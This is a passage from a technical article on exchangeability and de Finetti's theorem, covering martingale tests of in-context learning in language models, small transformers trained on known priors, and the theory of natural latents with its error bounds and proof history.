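where π gives the agent's probabilities for its own actions. These depend on what the agent has seen, but not on θ itself, so they cancel when one applies Bayes's theorem. The second product is the same in any order. A Bayesian agent's beliefs about θ therefore depend on which results followed which actions, and not on their order. The record as a whole need not be exchangeable. An agent that leaves a slot machine after every loss will never produce two losses in a row on the same machine.

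Some beliefs have no effect on what an agent does. The economists Evan Piermont and Roee Teper proved this for some beliefs about correlation in exploration problems, where an agent learns about options by trying them. For example, a player might be able to use only one of two slot machines each day, where each machine pays half the time regardless of past results. She may think that on any day both machines would pay or neither would, or that they pay independently. Every strategy has the same prospects under both beliefs, because she never sees both results from the same day. Her choices can still reveal a belief that the machines' long-run chances are related. If she thinks the same owner set the chances for both, a loss on one will make her less keen to play the other the next day.

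The cancellation in the formula above fails for someone else's actions if that person knew more about θ. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and a model learns from records of an expert who always opens the right one. In those records, opening the left box is conclusive evidence that the prize is on the left. The model has no information about where the prize is, so it starts by opening each box with probability 1/2. If it then updates on its own choice as it did on the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it chose. Pedro Ortega and colleagues analysed such errors in a 2021 paper on delusions in sequence models. They proposed treating the model's own actions as interventions, so that it learns from the results of an action but not from having chosen it.

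### The martingale test

Researchers mostly use the martingale test to check whether a trained model predicts in de Finetti's way. The test requires the model's present forecast to equal the average of its forecasts after one more observation drawn from its own predictions. Laplace's rule passes this test. For example, after two successes in three trials, it gives success a probability of 3/5. Another success would raise this to 4/6 and a failure would lower it to 3/6, so the average is 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5.

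Exchangeability implies this because swapping the next two observations leaves all probabilities unchanged. So the next observation has the same forecast as the one after it, and the forecast for the later one is the average that the test uses.

A model can pass the martingale test without being exchangeable. For example, a forecaster might assign probability 1/2 to seeing a 1 on each of the first two observations, then 3/4 on every later observation if the second was a 1, or 1/4 if it was a 0. After the first observation, its forecast is 1/2, and so is the average of its possible later forecasts. But because it learns only from the second observation, it gives the string 0, 1, 1 probability 3/16 and the reordering 1, 0, 1 probability 1/16.

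Forecasts can also ignore the order of past observations without the sequence being exchangeable. Mittal and colleagues give a counterexample in which the first two observations are independent, each a 1 with probability 2/3, and the chance of a 0 on the third is the average of the first two values, so swapping those two doesn't affect the third. If the sequence were exchangeable, then after a first 1, a 0 would be equally likely on the second and third observations. Instead, the chance of a 0 is 1/3 on the second and 5/6 on the third, averaged over the possible values of the second.

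For 0-1 data, the two conditions together guarantee exchangeability. If the next two observations have the same forecast, then "0, 1" must be as probable as "1, 0". If forecasts also ignore the order of past observations, any given continuation is equally probable after either pair. Swapping two neighbours therefore leaves the probability of the whole sequence unchanged, and repeated swaps can produce every reordering.

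### Tests on language models

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the martingale test to in-context learning, a language model's improvement on a task from examples in its prompt. They describe a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The order of the patients is irrelevant by design, so the forecast for a patient should not depend on whether the model fills in that patient's result first or last.

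Falck and colleagues used simpler data in their experiments. They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. In one experiment, each model saw 50 outcomes of a biased coin and continued the sequence. The researchers compared statistics from these continuations with the range expected from a Bayesian with a uniform prior. Most models stayed within the range over 25 further outcomes, with GPT-4 the main exception, but deviations were more frequent over 100 outcomes. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with symptoms and diseases described in words.

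Falck and colleagues acknowledge that long continuations are a hard test, so they give more weight to short ones. A model with a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each step will do so at least once in 63% of continuations of 100 steps.

A language model that gave every reordering of a sentence the same probability would be useless, so Ye and Namkoong claim exchangeability only for larger units, such as question-answer pairs. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) likewise treats exchangeability as an assumption about the data within a task, not about the network. This assumption explains why a user would want exchangeable predictions from a prompt made of interchangeable examples, but it does not show that a model makes them. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) points out that de Finetti's theorem applies to a transformer only if the transformer's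 own distribution over sequences is exchangeable.

The objection still has some force for lists of examples, because lists in ordinary text are often sorted or follow a pattern, and a model trained on such text has reason to give order some weight. A model that generates one item at a time gives every whole sequence a probability, and its forecasts are the conditional probabilities of that distribution. Falck and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a model that fails is not following "any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". The failures count against a narrower hypothesis, that the model treats the examples as i.i.d. given an unknown parameter. The drug company needs that hypothesis to hold, and a user who knows that order is irrelevant cannot rely on these models to ignore it.

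One practical response is to shuffle the examples several times and average the model's forecasts. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, did this with Qwen2.5-14B and two smaller models. Shuffling addresses only the order of past examples, so they also added an imagined example to the prompt and discarded it if the average forecast changed too much. They used the results to separate uncertainty that more data would remove from noise that would remain.

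The benefits were uneven. In one choice task with five options, exploring according to removable uncertainty instead of total uncertainty reduced the average loss per trial in the worst runs from 0.199 to 0.092. In recognising questions from an unfamiliar dataset, removable uncertainty did better in four of six pairings and worse in two. Jayasekera and colleagues call their method approximately Bayesian because a model can pass both checks without being exchangeable.

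*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions, using Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Each model answered the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. In the paper's Llama example, the average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five answers sampled separately removed most of the drift, and training the models to make early forecasts match later ones also reduced it.

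Forecasts that settled were not always accurate. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly. When Kim and colleagues used its repeated answers instead, accuracy was 50% without the five starting answers and 78% with them. A steady average is also not enough to satisfy the martingale property, because forecasts could still move predictably after particular answers.

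*Martingale Score* (2025) uses the martingale property to study a model's reasoning about a single question. The score measures whether the model's initial belief predicts how that belief will change. A Bayesian's initial belief does not predict the change, so a model that reliably moves further towards its initial view is entrenching it. This test does not need exchangeability, because any Bayesian's probability for a fixed claim must satisfy the martingale property. That makes it a fairer test of general rationality than asking a model to continue a sequence of coin tosses.

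The language models that Falck, Jayasekera, Kim and their colleagues tested are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The results may not hold for these newer models, which could do better or worse. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on coin tosses, possibly because its developers had trained it further to follow instructions.

### Small transformers with a known prior

Researchers can run a much more precise test by training a transformer themselves. For each training sequence, they draw a new latent parameter from a known prior and generate the sequence from it. The exact Bayesian predictor then minimises the expected training loss, so they can measure how close the trained network comes to it.

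Ye and Namkoong compared several ways of making such a network insensitive to order and found it most effective to change which earlier items the network can use when processing each item. In their experiments, this greatly improved recovery of the correct distribution over the latent parameter, using a network with 41 times fewer parameters. Mittal and colleagues later pointed out that this design makes only the forecasts order-invariant, and their counterexample shows that this is not enough for exchangeability. In their tests on simulated curves, a standard transformer performed about as well as this design on sequences of the length used in training and about 10% better on longer ones, and it learned from up to 20% less data. An ordinary network may thus come closer to exchangeable predictions by learning from exchangeable data than a network with half of the symmetry built in.

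In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on pairs of datasets and latent variables, so that it outputs samples of the latent variables directly. For several standard statistical models, these samples were very similar to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an established but slower method. This shows that transformers can do Bayesian inference for these models. The result does not depend on de Finetti's theorem, because the researchers specified the latent variables themselves.

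*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) gives the most precise comparison between transformers and exact Bayesian predictors. Feder and Urbanke trained one small transformer on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8 and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases, then tested both on coins of the first kind. Over 256 tosses, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. Two exact Bayesian predictors that used the training distributions as priors differed by 2.290 bits.

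Most of their other sequences came from Markov chains, so the relevant symmetry is Markov exchangeability. In one case, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of independent components, and the code matching symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers lost 0.13 to 0.14 bits more per symbol than a predictor that knew the chain. By the same measure, a Bayesian predictor would lose 0.124 bits if it didn't know about the pairs and 0.038 if it did. Eight-layer transformers with more training reached 0.040.

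Feder and Urbanke also predicted a failure. They trained a transformer on 64 symbols with a fixed code for pairs, then scrambled the symbols so that the code no longer applied. An exact Bayesian predictor with the training prior can't fully adapt to this change, however long the sequence. For one version of the test, they calculated a permanent loss of 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's loss was 2.309 and the exact Bayesian predictor's was 2.299, so the transformer had learned the prior's limitation too.

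Aswadi and colleagues trained transformers on a limited number of tasks and recovered their implicit priors from long continuations. With eight regression tasks, the recovered prior matched those eight. With many tasks, it moved towards the wider population from which the tasks were drawn. When the eight-task transformer was given prompts from outside its training tasks, the recovered prior matched neither the eight tasks nor the wider population. The transformer may have departed from both priors, or its continuations may not have been exchangeable enough for the method to work, and the researchers could not tell which. They also say it is unknown whether the method works on large language models.

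Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested small transformers that choose between options with unknown rewards. Theorists had shown that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this kind of training leads to Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best. Chen and colleagues sorted the records by reward, or replaced the rewards with others that had the same average for each option. An exact Bayesian would ignore such changes in these tasks. The transformers' choices shifted systematically in every test, and a network designed to ignore order still responded to the replacements.

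With 5,000 simulated environments per test, even small shifts would be statistically significant, and a sorted record is very unlike anything in the networks' training data. The martingale tests avoid the second problem because the transformers generate the records themselves. One transformer, DPT′, failed all of these tests, but an exact Bayesian might fail them too. DPT′ learns to generate the best option together with that option's reward. Suppose option A gives a reward half the time, and option B gives one with probability 0.9 or 0.1, each equally likely. B is best with probability 1/2, but DPT′ always generates B's reward as if its probability were 0.9. Someone who updated on that reward as if it were an ordinary one would then give an average probability of 0.82 that B is best. Averaged over whether DPT′ generates A or B, that probability would be 0.66 instead of 0.5.

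Another transformer, GDPT, learns to predict the next choice and reward in ordinary records, which makes its failures better evidence. It failed all but two of its martingale tests, but in tasks with normally distributed rewards it earned almost as much as Thompson sampling. An agent can therefore choose well without having the beliefs that de Finetti's theorem would assign to it.

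## Natural latents, 2023 to 2026

Two observers with the same exchangeable beliefs about an endless series of coin tosses also have the same mixing distribution, because only one fits those beliefs. In general, though, agents who make the same predictions can explain them by different hidden quantities, or latents, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. John Wentworth and David Lorell look for conditions under which the agents' latents must match anyway. They first set out the mathematics in a 2023 post, *Natural Latents*. Their 2025 paper of the same title gives a cleaner version, which they hope will help people and AI systems translate between their concepts.

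### Mediation and redundancy

The paper's two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to a pair of observables. Each has a latent that satisfies mediation, meaning that the observables are independent given the latent. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

She has that guarantee if her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means either observable alone is enough to recover it. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Suppose someone secretly picks a red or a blue pair of dice and rolls one die in each of two rooms. An observer in either room can see the colour, and anyone who knows the colour learns nothing about one room from the other. The colour is therefore a natural latent. Bob's latent might be the colour together with yesterday's weather, or everything visible in one room. In both cases, the colour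 is a function of his latent.

The proof is short when the latent is discrete. Suppose M satisfies mediation and R satisfies redundancy, and fix a value of M. The observables are now independent, so the values of R computed from two of them are also independent. By redundancy, these two values are always equal. If R has a particular value with probability p, both calculations give that value with probability p² because they are independent, and with probability p because they always agree. So p = p², and p is either 0 or 1. Each value of M therefore allows only one value of R, which makes R a function of M.

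Alice's natural latent can serve as R and Bob's latent as M. If Bob's latent is also natural, the argument works with the roles swapped too, so each latent is a function of the other.

Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob could use the first observable as his latent, because once it is known, the second gives no further information about it. He could likewise use the second. For Alice's latent to be a function of any latent Bob might use, it must therefore be a function of each observable alone.

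This part of the argument relies on a rather strange Bob, who stores one observable whole in order to predict the other. An agent with limited memory would probably not do this, and Alice might need only a condition weaker than redundancy to translate her latent into that agent's terms. Wentworth and Lorell claim necessity only when there are no further constraints on Bob's latent.

### Two batches of coin flips

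Few real latents satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits of entropy. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy before anyone sees it and none afterwards. The redundancy error for an observable is the entropy left in the latent after seeing that observable. The mediation error is the information that one observable still carries about the other given the latent. Given Bob's latent, the entropy of Alice's latent is at most Bob's mediation error plus Alice's two redundancy errors.

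Many pairs of observables have no good natural latent. Suppose the first is a fair coin toss and the second is a copy of the result that is wrong 10% of the time. They share 0.53 bits of information. An empty latent has no redundancy error, but its mediation error is the full 0.53 bits. Using the toss as the latent removes the mediation error but gives a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, the uncertainty about the toss that remains after seeing the copy. No other function of the two has a smaller total error.

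The paper's worked example has better observables. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior on the bias, in two batches of 1,000 flips. One latent is the bias, which satisfies mediation exactly. The other is the median of the first batch, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, so it records which side came up more often. The second batch nearly always has the same median unless the bias is close to 1/2, and knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

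Doubling this error gives a bound of about 0.12 bits on how uncertain someone who knows the bias is about the median. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so the doubling is unnecessary and the bound could be 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The median is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. If Carol knows only that heads were more common in the first batch, she can still learn a lot about the second batch from the exact number of heads in the first.

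### The half-bit that remains

If an infinite sequence of tosses is exchangeable, any two separate batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies the mediation condition. Exchangeability does not guarantee redundancy, because a single toss reveals very little about the bias, but two long batches give similar estimates of it. Wentworth and Lorell use the same reasoning to call the bias of a die an approximate natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls.

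They do not calculate the error in that example. It is infinite by the strict measure above, because no finite batch determines every digit of the bias. In earlier work they used a looser measure, the information that the second batch adds about the latent once the first is known. This is easy to estimate for a coin.

After n flips, the range of plausible biases has a width proportional to 1/√n. Each halving of the width takes one bit of information, so the flips provide about ½ log₂ n bits about the bias, plus a constant that depends on the prior. A second batch of n flips raises the first term to ½ log₂ 2n, so it adds about half a bit whether each batch has a thousand flips or a million. For a six-sided die, which has five independent probabilities to estimate, the second batch adds about 2.5 bits.

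With a uniform prior, the constant is about −0.6. One batch of 1,000 flips provides 4.4 bits about the bias and two batches provide 4.9 bits, so the batches have 4.4 + 4.4 − 4.9 = 3.9 bits in common. A coarser latent can capture part of this shared information. For example, we can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into equal ranges and let the latent be the range that contains the proportion of heads in the first batch. The first batch determines this latent exactly, and the other errors are roughly as follows.

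| Number of ranges | Redundancy error for the second batch (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

With 100,000 flips in each batch, the redundancy error for two ranges falls to 0.006 bits, but the mediation error rises to 6.2 bits. The mediation error rises because longer batches share information about more digits of the bias, while the latent still records only one bit. Wentworth described this trade-off in the comments on the 2025 post *$500 Bounty Problem*. Removing the later digits of the bias from the latent makes the redundancy conditions easier to satisfy but leaves more dependence between the batches.

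The trade-off disappears in de Finetti's infinite sequence. If the tosses are divided into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones, the long-run proportion of heads in either half gives the bias exactly. The halves are also independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact natural latent. Finite batches never get close to this by the half-bit measure. Larger batches determine more digits of the bias, but there is always a next digit that one batch leaves uncertain and the other helps to determine.

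### Natural latents without exchangeability

De Finetti starts from a judgement of symmetry and derives a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell start with agents who already have such latents and ask when one agent's latent is a function of another's. Their theorems require no symmetry between the observables. In the dice example, the die in one room could have six sides and the other twenty, and the colour would still be a natural latent.

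In April 2025, a commenter on *$500 Bounty Problem* raised the connection with de Finetti. The observables in all the examples given seemed to be i.i.d. given the latent, so the commenter asked for an example where they were not, and wondered whether the literature on de Finetti's theorem might help. The commenter also saw an obstacle, because this literature derives conditional independence from symmetry, whereas the problem was to derive one conditional independence from another.

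Wentworth first replied that natural latents require i.i.d. observables by definition. The commenter pointed out that they require only independence, and gave the example of two coins whose biases differ but determine each other. Wentworth agreed. If the second coin's chance of heads is the square of the first's, for example, a long batch of flips of either coin reveals both chances, even though the two coins' results are not interchangeable.

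### From stochastic to deterministic latents

A latent with small errors by the looser measure is a stochastic natural latent, and one with small errors by the strict measure is deterministic. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a 2024 post, introduced the strict version. The difference matters because a stochastic latent can contain irrelevant noise. In the dice example, Alice could add an unrelated coin toss to the colour. Neither room provides any information about the toss, so the second room adds nothing to what the first reveals, and the looser condition holds. But Bob cannot work out the toss from his own latent.

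With stochastic latents, the argument for translation also needs an assumption about how the agents' latents are related, which *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) states as independence given the data. Deterministic latents don't need this assumption because they are functions of the data, but stochastic latents are easier to find in a dataset.

If a stochastic latent satisfies the natural latent conditions exactly, removing the noise leaves a deterministic one. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a similar result holds approximately. They published a proof that August in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with errors at most nine times as large. One step replaced the original latent with a new value sampled given a single observable. They believed they had shown that this could increase the errors only by a limited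 factor.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood spent about twenty hours working through the proof before they found a fatal flaw in that step. The step used an approximation that works when the ratio of two probabilities is close to 1, but applied it to probabilities that could shrink towards zero without their ratio getting closer to 1. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until the increase in error had no limit. At the end of October, Lorell showed in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* that the step works with a different measure of error.

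The conjecture still looked true. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen searched numerically for a case in which the best deterministic latent was much worse than the best stochastic one. The largest ratio of total errors they found was about 1.82 for observables with two possible values and about 1.79 for observables with three, although the search was less reliable for three.

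In August 2026 Lorell announced a proof, written with the help of language models and checked by the program Lean. It shows that, for any two observables with finitely many values, if some latent has stochastic errors totaling E bits, then some function of the observables has deterministic errors totaling at most 1771 × E bits. Others soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96. The constant can't go below about 1.95, because another computer-checked result gives a case with that ratio, which is slightly higher than in any case Harwood and Gillen had found.

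Even a constant of 96 is too large to give a useful bound for Carol's coin. The bias has no mediation error and two stochastic redundancy errors of half a bit each, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. An empty latent has a total error of only 3.9 bits, and the sixteen ranges have about 1.3. A constant of 2 would give a useful bound of 2 bits. With a constant of 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic total below one bit only if the stochastic errors total about 0.01 bits or less.

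The theorem limits only the total error. A version that also required the deterministic latent to have no more mediation error than the stochastic one would be false. In the earlier example of a coin toss and its faulty copy, a stochastic latent that reveals the toss one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank removes 1% of the dependence, with a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. An empty latent removes none of the dependence, and every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits.

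### When agents only nearly agree

Alice and Bob must also divide what they observe the same way. Suppose they both treat the colours in the two rooms as one observable and the numbers as the other. If all the dice are fair and of the same kind, the numbers carry no information about the colour, so the colour is no longer a natural latent. The theorems do not determine which division to use. The choice also affects the size of the errors, which is why Wentworth and Lorell group die rolls into two batches instead of treating each roll as an observable.

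Agreement on predictions is a more delicate assumption. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post, describes a channel that carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is random noise. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart in relative entropy, which seems small for a million-bit message. Yet the message is very nearly a natural latent for Alice, while an empty latent, which contains no information about hers, is very nearly natural for Bob.

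The post suggests measuring disagreement differently, adding a condition to the definition of a natural latent, or having both agents look for latents in a single true distribution. Another attempt uses latents that each agent constructs by resampling every observable from the others. In the example, these still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the observables. A later addition proves a general bound for such latents, but the bound weakens as the number of observables grows.

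One commenter doubted that the result was a problem, since a short paper with decisive evidence can rightly change how a researcher models a whole system. The commenter also thought a realistic agent would keep the two hypotheses separate and find a latent for each. This seems a good answer for the channel, where the agents nearly agree only in a technical sense. Odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1 are about a million billion to one, and comparing the input with the output once would settle the dispute. The counterexample is more troubling for parts of the world that the agents rarely observe, where such a disagreement could last.

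### Condensation and trained networks

A single natural latent also fits poorly when data has several layers of structure. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) gives an example with 36 points in four clusters, which form two larger groups. A point in one cluster gives little information about the exact centre of another, so a latent that can be inferred from each point cannot include all the centres.

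Sam Eisenstat's theory of Condensation allows a separate latent for every subset of the observables. Here there could be one for each cluster's centre, one for each larger group and one for the shape shared by all the clusters. To score a model on a set of points, one adds up the entropies of all the latents that contribute to any of them and compares the total with the entropy of the points. The total can't be smaller, and a good model keeps the excess small for every set. If two models have no excess for any set, each latent in one is a function of the other's latents for the same subset and the larger sets containing it.

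The post shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. Any natural latent can serve as the only shared latent in a condensation, with at most twice the error. Conversely, a condensation provides a weaker kind of natural latent for any set of observables. This latent can be recovered from all but one of the observables, but not necessarily from each alone.

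Evidence from trained networks is still indirect. Wentworth and Lorell point to interpretable features in neural networks and to similarities between the internal representations of different networks. These findings suggest that concepts often converge, but they do not show that the shared concepts satisfy mediation and redundancy. In reply to a reader of the 2025 paper, one of them wrote that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models is probably very confused about it.

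Small transformers trained on coin tosses might make a better first test, since researchers know the correct latent, which is the coin's bias. They could train two networks separately and check whether both represent the bias to about the precision that either half of a sequence supports. The half-bit calculation implies that the networks could reasonably differ in the last digit or so.
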